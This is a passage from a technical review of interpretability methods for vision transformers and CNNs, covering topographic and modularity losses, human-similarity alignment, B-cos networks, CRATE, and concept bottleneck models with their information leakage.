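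Accuracy at α = 0.1 was as good as in the ordinary model, so a loss of accuracy doesn't explain the concentration either. The statistical evidence is weaker, because Ranka and colleagues get p < 0.0001 by treating 20 classes in each of three models as 60 separate results, and classes within one model aren't independent. Comparing only the averages for the three seeds gives p = 0.082. The test also measures how much the output changes, so it doesn't show that the 16 units are enough for the model to recognise the class.

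Neuron monosemanticity, measured by how unevenly a unit's activation is spread across classes, stayed flat. The share of neurons above 0.5 on this scale rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from one neuron to three in a layer of 384. Ranka and colleagues suggest that such measures miss a real gain at the level of circuits, and note that class labels could miss neurons for textures or parts. Both points are fair, but a stronger causal effect doesn't show what the units represent. Two neighbouring neurons that both mix stripes with piano keys satisfy TopoLoss just as well as two that respond only to stripes.

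The study's third result, that TopoLoss reduces superposition, is hard to interpret. The number of active SAE features per token fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. But Ranka and colleagues describe the SAE as a TopK model with k = 32, which allows at most 32 active features per token. An SAE in their appendix that uses an L1 penalty has similarly high counts, so the main figures may come from that type. Either way, an SAE that uses more than half of its 2,048 features on every token does little to separate them. Ranka and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy statistically explained 72% of the variation in the number of active features across the nine models. The strong TopoLoss models were the least accurate.

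### Dividing a layer into modules

Another way to make a network easier to study is to divide it into parts that barely interact. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that a loss term can make small networks more modular with little drop in accuracy. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such modules have clearer roles.

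They divide each layer's inputs and outputs into groups and measure how much of the squared weight stays within matching groups:

C = Σ W² within groups / Σ W² overall

With four equal groups, random weights give a C of about 0.25, and completely separate modules give 1. Golechha and colleagues subtract λC from the ordinary loss, so training favours a high C. They assign neurons to the groups arbitrarily, and training determines what each group does.

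In a CNN trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this made class circuits smaller. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the modular network's. Deleting the connections between groups can't by itself explain the difference, because they made up less than 0.4% of the model. The rest of the network must have reorganised, which Zhang's pruning did not achieve in a ViT.

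To see what the modules do, Golechha and colleagues switched off one module at a time, then all but one. The modular CNN's modules specialised by class about as much as arbitrary groups of neurons in the ordinary CNN, although one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. In Gemma, a language model that they finetuned on chemistry questions, the modules didn't specialise by topic and performance got worse. They concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". An earlier version of the work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), had reported benefits on automated measures.

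The formula helps explain the result, because C depends only on the total squared weight within and between groups. Rotating the neurons inside a group changes neither total, so the loss is the same whether a module has separate neurons for stripes and piano keys or two neurons that mix them. The loss also doesn't reward grouping related classes, so one module could handle both trucks and frogs as long as little weight connects it to the others.

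Another, deeper reason may be that a loss that reduces connections between modules can organise the network's computation without organising its concepts. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al.) compared modules based on what units receive from the input with modules based on how units affect the output, and the two groupings hardly agreed. Units that help to produce the same answer don't necessarily respond to the same things.

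If modules don't specialise by themselves, a designer can assign each one a category. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer module on top of CLIP's image vectors. During training, each group of neurons receives images from only one broad category. The loss rewards strong activity for image pairs from the same category and weak activity for mixed pairs.

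Some neurons had recognisable themes. One in the first layer responded to eggnog, one in the second to things that fasten or link, such as chains and padlocks, and one in the third to water in the background. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from its top 20 images, and the description fitted about 83% of those images. But Tang and colleagues scored only neurons whose top images were already similar according to CLIP, so the figure doesn't describe a typical neuron. The module is also separate from CLIP and leaves CLIP's units unchanged. Tang and colleagues also trained whole networks with the method, but these reached only 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.9% for ordinary training.

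None of these experiments tests a clusterability loss in a ViT. Such a loss might have the same effect as pruning did in Zhang's ViTs, whose MLP blocks became more modular without gaining more selective neurons.

### Learning from human similarity judgments

The most successful of the four losses rewards the arrangement of whole images instead of the behaviour of single units. It comes from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2025.

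The human data come from an *odd-one-out* task. People see three images, such as a zebra, a horse and a piano, and choose the one that fits least well. Choosing the piano implies that the zebra and the horse are the most similar pair. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together across many third images. This avoids asking people to rate similarity numerically.

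Human judgments are too expensive to collect for millions of images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate them:

1. They started with SigLIP and trained a linear map on its image vectors to match human choices about 1,854 objects. The teacher then predicted 61.7% of choices, close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreement among people.
2. They used the teacher's vectors to divide ImageNet into clusters, and drew sets of three images with two from one cluster and one from another.
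3. For each set, the teacher gave a probability that each pair was the most similar one.
4. They finetuned other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives zebra and horse a probability of 0.8, and each pair with the piano 0.1. A student that gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a loss of

0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 2 × 0.1 log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.19

The loss is zero when the probabilities match. Another term keeps the student's weights close to their pretrained values, so that training doesn't erase what the student had already learned.

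Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on new odd-one-out judgments they collected from 473 people. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as the majority of people. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Kind of comparison | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–57.7% for most models | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
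| At category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The biggest gains were for broad categories, where a supervised ViT-B had barely beaten guessing. The trained models can score higher than people because an individual often disagrees with the majority answer, and a model that has learned the typical answer disagrees with it less often.

In the original ViT-B, the vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, they were closer to those for other animals. More generally, training moved images from the same category closer together and images from different broad categories further apart. This is good evidence of semantic structure because the test used new human judgments instead of the teacher's own scores. MonoLoss has no comparable test.

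Accuracy also rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models had to learn new classes from one example each, and by up to 9.5 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Human categories seem to be useful for these tasks, so improving semantic structure didn't require sacrificing accuracy here.

The Max Planck Society's press release, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, describes the work as making AI less of a "black box". That is true of the overall arrangement, since a person can now better predict which images the model treats as alike. But nobody appears to have tested whether individual neurons became easier to understand, and the training gives little reason to expect that they did. As with Gram anchoring, a loss that compares only similarities can't favour one neuron for animals over a hundred neurons that each carry a little of that information. The term that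 keeps the weights near their old values also makes it likely that many neurons still respond to much the same mixtures as before.

Colin and colleagues found clearer features in models that agreed with people's coarse judgments, which is a reason for optimism, but the new data fit that pattern poorly. Before alignment training, supervised ViT-B agreed least with people about broad categories and DINOv2 agreed most, whereas people in Colin and colleagues' study found supervised ViT-B's features the easiest to locate and DINOv2's the hardest. The studies may have used different versions of the supervised model, and they measured agreement differently, so the mismatch doesn't refute the pattern. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their trained models, so someone could give people the pointing and naming tasks with the same ViT before and after alignment, training only the SAEs.

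## Can layers be designed so that their computation is readable?

Researchers have designed layers whose arithmetic a person can follow, but following the arithmetic doesn't reveal what each unit represents. The two most studied designs in ViTs are B-cos networks and CRATE. B-cos networks change the basic operation of a neuron so that the network's entire computation on an image reduces to a single matrix, which can be drawn as a picture. CRATE keeps the overall structure of a transformer but derives each layer from a mathematical objective.

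### A unit that rewards alignment

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The sum is large when the input points in the same direction as the weights, but it can also be large just because the input or the weights are. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace this operation with

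B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number the designer chooses. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit with weights of length 1.

Suppose B is 2 and all inputs also have length 1. Then ŵᵀx is the cosine, and the output is the cosine squared. An input with a cosine of 0.9 produces 0.81, and one with a cosine of 0.3 produces 0.09. The first input gets nine times the response of the second, whereas a linear unit would give it three times the response.

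The output can't exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only if the input and the weights point in the same direction. Training that raises the score of the correct class therefore pulls the weights towards patterns found in images of that class. In a small CNN on CIFAR-10, strengthening this alignment by raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%, but made the explanations much better at marking the right part of the image.

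### One matrix for each image

A B-cos unit is nonlinear because its scaling factor depends on the input. For any one image, however, the factor is fixed, so the unit computes a weighted sum. For example, if a unit has weights (0.8, 0.6) and its input is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.96. With B = 2, the scaling factor equals this cosine, so the effective weights are 0.96 × (0.8, 0.6), or about (0.77, 0.58). The output is about 0.92, and each of the two input values contributes about 0.46.

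The same reasoning applies to a whole layer, whose effective weights form a matrix. Passing an image x through L layers means multiplying by one such matrix after another:

output = W̃_L · … · W̃₂ · W̃₁ · x = W(x) · x

Since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, the network has applied a single matrix W(x) to the image, with one row per class. The "zebra" row holds a weight for every pixel and colour channel, and multiplying each weight by the pixel's value gives that pixel's contribution to the zebra score. The row can also serve as a colour picture, because training has pulled the weights towards what zebras look like. Böhle and colleagues give each pixel six channels, adding 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b to red, green and blue. Without these additions, a black pixel would have a value of zero in every channel and could never contribute to the score.

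Attention fits this scheme with little change. For a given image, an attention pattern is a fixed set of mixing weights, so the block's output is again a weighted sum of its inputs. Böhle and colleagues put a B-cos layer only at the end of each attention block, to combine the heads, because leaving the rest linear worked best.

For a given input, a ReLU network also reduces to a matrix. But as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, the matrix's weights don't generally line up with the input, so an image of them is usually hard to read. Ordinary networks also add constants, called biases, that can't be attributed to any pixel. B-cos layers have no biases, so in a B-cos CNN the pixel contributions add up to exactly the class score.

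In a ViT, the vectors that mark each token's position aren't part of the image, so the map leaves out whatever they add to the score. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it didn't harm the explanations in their experiments.

An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that an input's contribution equals the effect of removing it. In the example above, each input contributes 0.46. If the second input drops to zero, the cosine also falls, to 0.8, and the output drops by 0.54 to 0.38, which is more than the 0.46 the map assigned to that input. Removing part of an image changes the effective weights of what remains, and in a ViT it also changes the attention patterns. The map shows how the score breaks down for this image, but it can't show why a head attended where it did or precisely what would happen without the stripes.

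### Accuracy and localisation in B-cos ViTs

Böhle and colleagues tested the maps by arranging images of four different classes in a square and measuring how much of each class's positive contribution fell on the correct quarter. A map that spreads its contributions evenly would score 25%. They used the images that each model classified correctly and with the most confidence, so the scores come from favourable cases.

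The table compares the B-cos maps with heatmaps of standard ViTs made using integrated gradients, a common post-hoc method. "Stem" marks models with four convolutional layers in front of the transformer.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, standard | ImageNet accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, standard with integrated gradients | Localisation, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 39.8% | 69.8% |
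| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 41.2% | 72.1% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 42.1% | 74.6% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 41.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B with stem | 76.8% | 77.1% | 42.0% | 86.5% |
| ViT-L with stem | 77.9% | 77.8% | 42.0% | 87.3% |

The smallest model lost ten points of accuracy, while the large ones lost almost none. The stem improved localisation by 12 to 17 points, depending on model size. Böhle and colleagues suspect that without the stem, the first attention layers mix patches that look alike but belong to different things. If so, much of the improvement comes from the CNN prior that neighbouring pixels belong together.

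A faithful map can also be unhelpful. Some of the B-cos CNNs learned to give every class a large positive score from the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Their maps accurately highlighted the edges of every photograph but gave a viewer little information about the object. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets to favour positive evidence for the correct class. This counts in favour of the method, since a heatmap tuned to look good might have hidden the behaviour.

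### Converting a trained model

*B-cosification* (NeurIPS 2024) avoids training from scratch by treating an ordinary network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and some biases. The conversion sets B to 2, deletes the biases and finetunes the model for 90 epochs. A ResNet-18's localisation score was about 87% with B = 2 and no biases, 47% if the biases stayed, and 34% if B stayed at 1. Deleting the biases makes the maps complete, but that alone was not enough. Much of the gain came from the pressure towards alignment that raising B adds.

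| Model | B-cos from scratch (90 epochs) | Converted | Standard, trained as long as the converted model | Epochs of finetuning to match B-cos from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 10 |
| ViT-S | 69.2% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 10 |
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 57 |
| ViT-L | 75.1% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 66 |

Conversion reached the accuracy of a from-scratch B-cos model nine times faster for the two smallest ViTs, but only 1.4 times faster for ViT-L. The two largest models with a convolutional stem never matched their from-scratch versions. The speedup is therefore smallest for large models, which take the most compute to train.

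The paper reports that converted models often beat the originals, but the originals had only half as much training. The converted models in the table are 0.2 to 2.8 points less accurate than standard ViTs trained for just as long. A variant that scales the weights to length 1 did better, and its ViT-B reached 76.9%, above the standard model's 75.8%. The design therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy for mid-sized ViTs.

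Across CNNs and ViTs, the converted models' maps localised about as well as those of B-cos models trained from scratch, and 33 to 71 points better than the same kind of map for the original models. Weights from ordinary training evidently did not prevent good maps. This is only weak evidence against Zhang's idea that ordinary training fixes how a computation is organised, because the maps concern pixels rather than hidden units, which could have kept most of their old roles.

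The converted CLIP model was the version built on ResNet-50, so it isn't evidence about ViTs. Finetuning taught it to reproduce the original's image vectors. The original's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 60%. The converted model reached 59% when finetuned on ImageNet photographs, but only 52% when finetuned on captioned web images. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 54% to 38% or less. Maps for the final image vector were also quite diffuse. They became sharp only when limited to the parts of the last layer most similar to the text prompt, so the sharp maps explained only a selected part of the computation.

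### What pathologists preferred

In *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024) trained small ViTs and B-cos ViTs to classify colorectal tissue and white blood cells. Two medical experts then looked at heatmaps for 32 tissue images and 56 blood cells, without knowing which model had produced each one, and ranked the models by how well they focused on features that matter for diagnosis. The B-cos models ranked significantly higher.

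The B-cos models were somewhat less accurate when trained from scratch. With the smaller architecture, accuracy was 91.1% instead of 92.7% on one tissue dataset and 87.1% instead of 90.1% on the blood cells. After transfer to a second tissue dataset with very uneven class sizes, the B-cos model had a better F1 score (61.0 against 57.1), which balances missed cases against false alarms, but slightly lower accuracy.

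The experts judged whether the maps looked medically sensible, not whether they were faithful to the model. The maps came from last-layer attention and a post-hoc attribution method, so the study didn't test the exact B-cos matrix. The standard ViT often highlighted the edges of cells, which the experts considered irrelevant. A third expert suggested that the model might have overfitted to patterns in the dataset that helped its performance. If so, the maps that looked less sensible were the useful ones, because they showed that the model relied on a shortcut.

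### From pixels to concepts

A map can faithfully show which pixels mattered even if the network's units don't each mean something. The map is exact because the layers collapse into one matrix, but that matrix doesn't show what the hidden layers compute. Suppose the zebra score for an image is s + g, where s comes from stripes and g from legs. One network might have a unit for s and a unit for g and add them. Another might have a unit for s + g, which it passes on, and a unit for s − g, which it ignores for this class. Both produce the same map, but only the first has units that a person could name.

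The B-cos formula does somewhat favor units that respond to a single feature. If a unit's weights point halfway between stripes and piano keys, its cosine with pure stripes is 0.71, and with B = 2 it outputs 0.5. A unit dedicated to stripes would output 1. Mixing features would reduce a linear unit's output less, to 0.71. Böhle and colleagues show directions in a B-cos CNN that respond to bicycle wheels, red beaks and faces with headgear. However, they chose directions that contributed strongly to the output, so the examples are weak evidence about a typical unit.

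*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) found that typical units are not very consistent. Its consistency score uses DINOv2 to compare the image regions that activate a unit in different photographs, then subtracts the score of a random map. The channels of a B-cos network scored 0.09, and the units of an SAE trained on the network's activations scored 0.37. In a user study, 38 volunteers also rated the SAE units as far more interpretable than the channels.

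FaCT combines the two methods. It takes a trained B-cos network, which stays frozen, and fits an SAE with 8,192 or 16,384 units at one or more layers, allowing at most 8 to 32 active units per patch. Then it inserts the SAE into the network, so that later layers receive only what the SAE rebuilds. Because neither the B-cos layers nor the SAE's encoder has biases, the result is a pair of sums:

class score = sum of the concepts' contributions

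concept activation = sum of the pixels' contributions

A ViT's position vectors are still an exception. The method works in both CNNs and ViTs and lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than three points.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a basketball photograph that the model classified as volleyball. The ordinary B-cos maps for the two classes didn't make the reason for the error clear. The concept sums showed that both scores drew on concepts for a ball, jerseys and bare limbs. This comes close to answering Rudin's complaint that heatmaps don't show how a network uses the pixels.

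An SAE is normally separate from the model's own computation, so information it fails to reconstruct can still influence the decision. In FaCT, all the information used for the decision passes through the SAE. However, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues fitted the SAE after training, so the B-cos layers make its concepts traceable but did not create them. Some concepts are also not very informative. In one layer, a small group contributed to every decision, and accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed them.

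### CRATE and its objective

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) derives its layers from a description of what good tokens should look like, whereas B-cos starts with a single unit. The tokens should fall into groups, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, which is roughly a flat sheet within the full space. For the zebra photograph, we might hope that the tokens for striped patches lie on one sheet and those for grass on another.

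Their measure builds on the *coding rate*, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store a set of tokens to a given precision ε. For N tokens of d numbers each, arranged as the columns of a matrix Z,

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ)

Take two tokens of two numbers each, with ε = 1 and logarithms to base 2. If both are (3, 0), the rate is about 2.1 bits. If they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 3.3 bits, because the tokens now extend in two directions. The full objective, called *sparse rate reduction*, is to

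maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Rᶜ is the total rate after projecting the tokens onto each of the subspaces U₁, U₂ and so on, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries in Z. In words, the tokens should be varied as a whole but compact within each subspace, and most of their entries should be zero.

The last term affects whether individual units can have meanings. Yu and colleagues point out that the first two terms stay the same if all the tokens rotate together with their subspaces. The number of zeros does change, because a rotation usually turns zeros into other numbers. CRATE's objective therefore favours features that line up with individual units, unlike losses that depend only on similarities between patches or images.

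### Compressing and sharpening

Each CRATE layer is meant to improve the objective a little, in two steps. The attention step reduces Rᶜ. Each head projects all the tokens onto its own subspace. Tokens that are similar in that subspace attend to each other, and each moves towards the average of those it attends to. A standard head has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but a CRATE head uses one matrix, U, for all three.

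Suppose two striped patches have the coordinates (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) in a head's subspace. Each patch attends about equally to itself and to the other, so the average is roughly (1, 0). Moving both patches halfway to this average gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their shared first coordinate stays the same, the difference between them halves, and the coding rate falls from 0.85 to 0.81 bits.

The second step takes the place of the MLP. It uses a learned dictionary D to rewrite each token with fewer nonzero entries:

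Z_next = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

where η is a step size. The expression is one step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding, known as ISTA. In the simplest case, where D leaves vectors unchanged, the middle term vanishes and the step subtracts a constant from every entry and sets negative results to zero. With a constant of 0.2, a token of (0.9, 0.15, −0.1) becomes (0.7, 0, 0). Strong entries survive and weak ones disappear.

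The objective shapes the layers but isn't part of the training loss. Yu and colleagues train CRATE on ImageNet labels, like any supervised ViT, and this training sets the subspaces and dictionaries. Whether the trained layers compress and sharpen therefore has to be measured. In a trained model, Yu and colleagues found that Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries both fell from layer to layer in most cases. Untrained models reduced them less effectively.

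Because its matrices do double duty, CRATE needs fewer parameters per layer than a ViT.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |

At similar sizes, CRATE trails ViT by 4.8 points for the small pair and 1.6 for the larger one. CRATE-Large has more than three times the parameters of CRATE-Base but scores only half a point higher, just below a ViT with a thirteenth as many parameters as CRATE-Large. These are the original 2023 models. Later designs in the same family, such as CRATE-α and ToST, are meant to scale better, so the gap isn't necessarily a limit of the approach.

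### Object outlines from labels alone

CRATE's attention maps follow objects even when the model is trained without self-supervision. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) trained CRATE and standard ViTs on class labels with the same data, optimiser and number of steps. They compared the map from each model's best attention head with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012.

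| Model, with 8-pixel patches | Training | Overlap with outlines (mean IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 14.1 |
| CRATE-S | Labels | 23.9 |
| ViT-S | DINO | 27.0 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 19.2 |
| CRATE-B | Labels | 23.6 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 27.3 |

Changing the architecture closed about three quarters of the gap between a supervised ViT and a DINO model at the small size, and about half at the base size. Different heads also seemed to pick out different parts of an animal. The scores are comparable only within the table, because they aren't on the same scale as those in the DINO paper, where a small DINO model with the same patch size scored 44.7.

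Yu and colleagues credit the white-box design for the outlines, and their ablations suggest that using a single matrix for queries, keys and values is crucial. One simple explanation is that when queries and keys are the same, a token attends most to tokens that resemble it in that head's subspace, so the attention map shows similarity. A standard head computes queries and keys with separate matrices, so a token can attend strongly to tokens unlike it. If this explanation is right, the outlines may come more from this one constraint on attention than from the full theory of sparse rate reduction.

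CRATE's advantage over supervised ViTs might also shrink if each model were compared at its best layer. The published attention maps come from CRATE's second-to-last layer, and *Teaching Matters* found that supervised ViTs do worst in late layers.

### Do the layers do what the derivation describes?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, argue that the attention step does the opposite of what its derivation promises. The coding rate is a sum of logarithms, and the derivation approximates each one by the start of a series:

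log v ≈ (v − 1) − ½(v − 1)²

CRATE drops the first term of the logarithm's Taylor expansion and reduces only the second, to obtain an update that resembles attention with a skip connection. But if v rises from 1.5 to 2, the second term falls from −0.125 to −0.5 while the logarithm increases, so a step that lowers the second term raises the coding rate. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by passing random tokens through 12 attention steps without the sparse-coding steps in between, and found that the rate increased at every layer.

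In the derivation, each new token is a mixture of the old token and the average, but the layer as built adds the average to the old token. This moves the two striped patches to about (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2) and raises the rate from 0.85 to 1.64 bits. These coordinates are exactly twice those given by the derivation. The patches have become more alike relative to their length, and scaling them back down in a later step would complete the compression. The rate may rise partly because the tokens grow longer, which would make the flaw less serious than it sounds.

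A departure that is harder to excuse is in how each head writes its result back. In the derivation, the head uses the same matrix U that it reads with, but the CRATE models use a separate learned matrix because it improves accuracy. Hu and colleagues write that this "sacrifices the mathematical interpretability", since the step no longer follows from the objective. They found that a transposed copy of U gives most of the same improvement without extra parameters, but that version doesn't follow from the objective either.

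Hu and colleagues then tracked the whole objective in models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, the objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. The same happened in several variants, including one with the sign of the attention step reversed. Since the objective improved even with the sign reversed, the improvement is not evidence that attention compresses. They suspect that the ReLU in the sparse-coding step causes much of the improvement.

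As training went on, the objective got worse at nearly every layer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress too much and that learning restores information the classifier needs. This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that training improves the layers' compression and sparsity. However, the two studies used different datasets, and the original study measured compression and sparsity separately instead of the combined objective.

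Yu and colleagues had always described the attention step as an approximation, and they wrote that other operations could replace any part of the design if they served the same purpose. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it gives less support to the claim that CRATE is "fully mathematically interpretable", because a reader who relies on the derivation would misjudge what a trained attention step does to the tokens. Hu and colleagues don't reject the objective itself, which predicted generalisation better than several established measures did and improved accuracy on both CIFAR datasets when added to the training loss.

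Even a flawless derivation of the layers would not establish what their units represent. In the longer version of the CRATE paper, also called *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a network counts as a white box if the motivation and structure of each layer are well understood. Someone could know that a head compresses tokens towards its subspace without knowing whether that subspace represents stripes, grass or a mixture of both. The sparse-coding outputs are the natural place to look for nameable units, since they are non-negative, mostly zero and tied to individual coordinates. The segmentation scores come from attention maps, so they don't test these outputs.

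## Do named concepts and prototypes mean what they are supposed to mean?

Often they don't. Concept bottleneck models and prototype networks compute the class score from units that have a name or an example picture attached, which makes the last step of a decision readable. But when researchers test those units, many respond to something other than what the name or picture suggests.

### From image to concepts to class

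Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image classifiers into bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. They trained each unit to match labels that people had supplied, such as "black wings". A second, much smaller network then predicted the class from the concept scores alone. Trained jointly, the two parts minimise

total loss = class loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

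The larger λ is, the closer the scores stay to the human labels and the less training shifts them towards whatever helps classification. In the *sequential* version, the concept units train first, and the classifier then learns from their scores.

Suppose a photograph shows a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, but the wings are in bright sunlight. The model gives "red body" a score of 0.9 and "black wings" only 0.2. If r and b are these two scores, and the class scores are

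cardinal = 2r − 2b

tanager = 2r + 2b − 2

then the cardinal wins by 1.4 to 0.2. A birdwatcher who notices the mistake sets "black wings" to 1. The scores become −0.2 and 1.8, and the model now predicts a tanager. Nobody had to retrain anything, or even know the name of the species.

Koh and colleagues tested this on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes. An ordinary CNN classified 82.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 80.1% for the joint bottleneck and 75.7% for the sequential one. The bottleneck units matched about 97% of the concept labels, and correcting several groups of concepts raised accuracy substantially.

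The bottleneck also helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint bottleneck model classified 51.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 37.3% for the ordinary model. Many species share the concept "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the model is less likely to confuse it with any of them.

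### Bottlenecks for vision transformers

The Concept Transformer builds a bottleneck out of attention. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, replace a ViT's classifier with a module that has one learned vector for each concept. Every patch token attends to these concept vectors. If α_pc is the attention from patch p to concept c, then

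γ_c = average of α_pc over all patches

score of class i = Σ γ_c β_ci

where β_ci is a learned number for how much concept c supports class i. An extra loss term, ‖A − H‖², pulls the table of attention weights A towards a table H that people have filled in, which records which patches show which concepts. On CUB, training with the locations of the birds' parts improved accuracy by 8–9%.

An example with handwritten digits shows how the module's attention weights can explain an error. The model had to classify each digit as odd or even, with the digits themselves as concepts. It called one 8 odd because it gave more attention to the concept "9" than to "8".

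Rigotti and colleagues prove that setting γ_c to zero always lowers the probability of the class that the concept supports most, and they call the explanations "faithful by design". The proof depends only on the module's additive structure, so it also holds with the extra loss term switched off, when nothing ties a concept vector to its name.

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer bottlenecks take them from CLIP or a language model. The influential *Label-free CBM* starts with a list of concepts that GPT-3 wrote from the class names. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a frozen CLIP ViT turns the image into 512 numbers, a concept layer turns those into concept scores, and a linear layer turns the scores into classes. Label-free CBM has 4,589 concepts for ImageNet, so its bottleneck is about nine times as wide as its input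 vector.

### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, built twelve earlier bottlenecks and a new one, EA-CBM, on the same CLIP ViT-L/14. Most designs scored a few points below a linear probe, which classifies CLIP's features directly, without concepts. The comparison used PACO-LVIS, which contains everyday objects with labelled parts, and Food101, which contains dishes.

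| Accuracy (%) | CUB | PACO-LVIS | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no concepts | 84.4 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 76.1 | 81.7 | 91.7 |
| Sequential CBM | 79.7 | 82.8 | 92.4 |
| Joint CBM | 57.1 | 79.0 | 93.0 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 79.6 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| EA-CBM | 86.0 | 88.4 | 92.5 |

EA-CBM beats the probe on two of these datasets, but it also retrains CLIP's last transformer block, which a linear probe keeps frozen. When Yan and colleagues froze that block, EA-CBM's accuracy on CUB fell to 75.5%, almost nine points below the probe. On PACO-LVIS, the frozen version was still slightly ahead of the probe, at 86.2%.

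The gap between concept bottlenecks and linear probes also depends on the task. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bottleneck using a strong recent encoder scored 96.1% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 96.6% for a linear probe. With an older CNN on Places365, a dataset of scenes, the bottleneck scored 35.4% and the probe 47.3%. Perhaps a list of concepts captures the difference between a zebra and a horse more easily than the difference between two kinds of room.

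High accuracy isn't necessarily good news for a bottleneck, however, because it can come from information that the concepts shouldn't contain.

### How a concept score can leak

Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the class. The score leaks if it reveals more about the class than the truth does.

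A model can encode such information in the decimals of a score, for example. The true value of "black wings" is the same for a tanager and a crow, but the model could score all tanagers 0.91 and all crows 0.97. Both scores round to "yes", but the classifier can use the difference to tell the birds apart.

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in a bottleneck for ImageNet100 with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with vocabulary from a text about Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85% both times.

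The reason is simple algebra. In label-free CBM, the concept scores are a linear function of the image vector f, and the class scores are a linear function of the concept scores:

class scores = W₂(W₁f) = (W₂W₁)f

Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to a single linear step. Suppose the image vector is (a, b) and the right score for "zebra" is 2a. If the unit named "jurisprudentes" computes a + b and the one named "handle" computes a − b, the classifier can get the right score by adding them. With thousands of concepts and only a few hundred numbers in the image vector, the classifier can recover those numbers from almost any set of named concepts.

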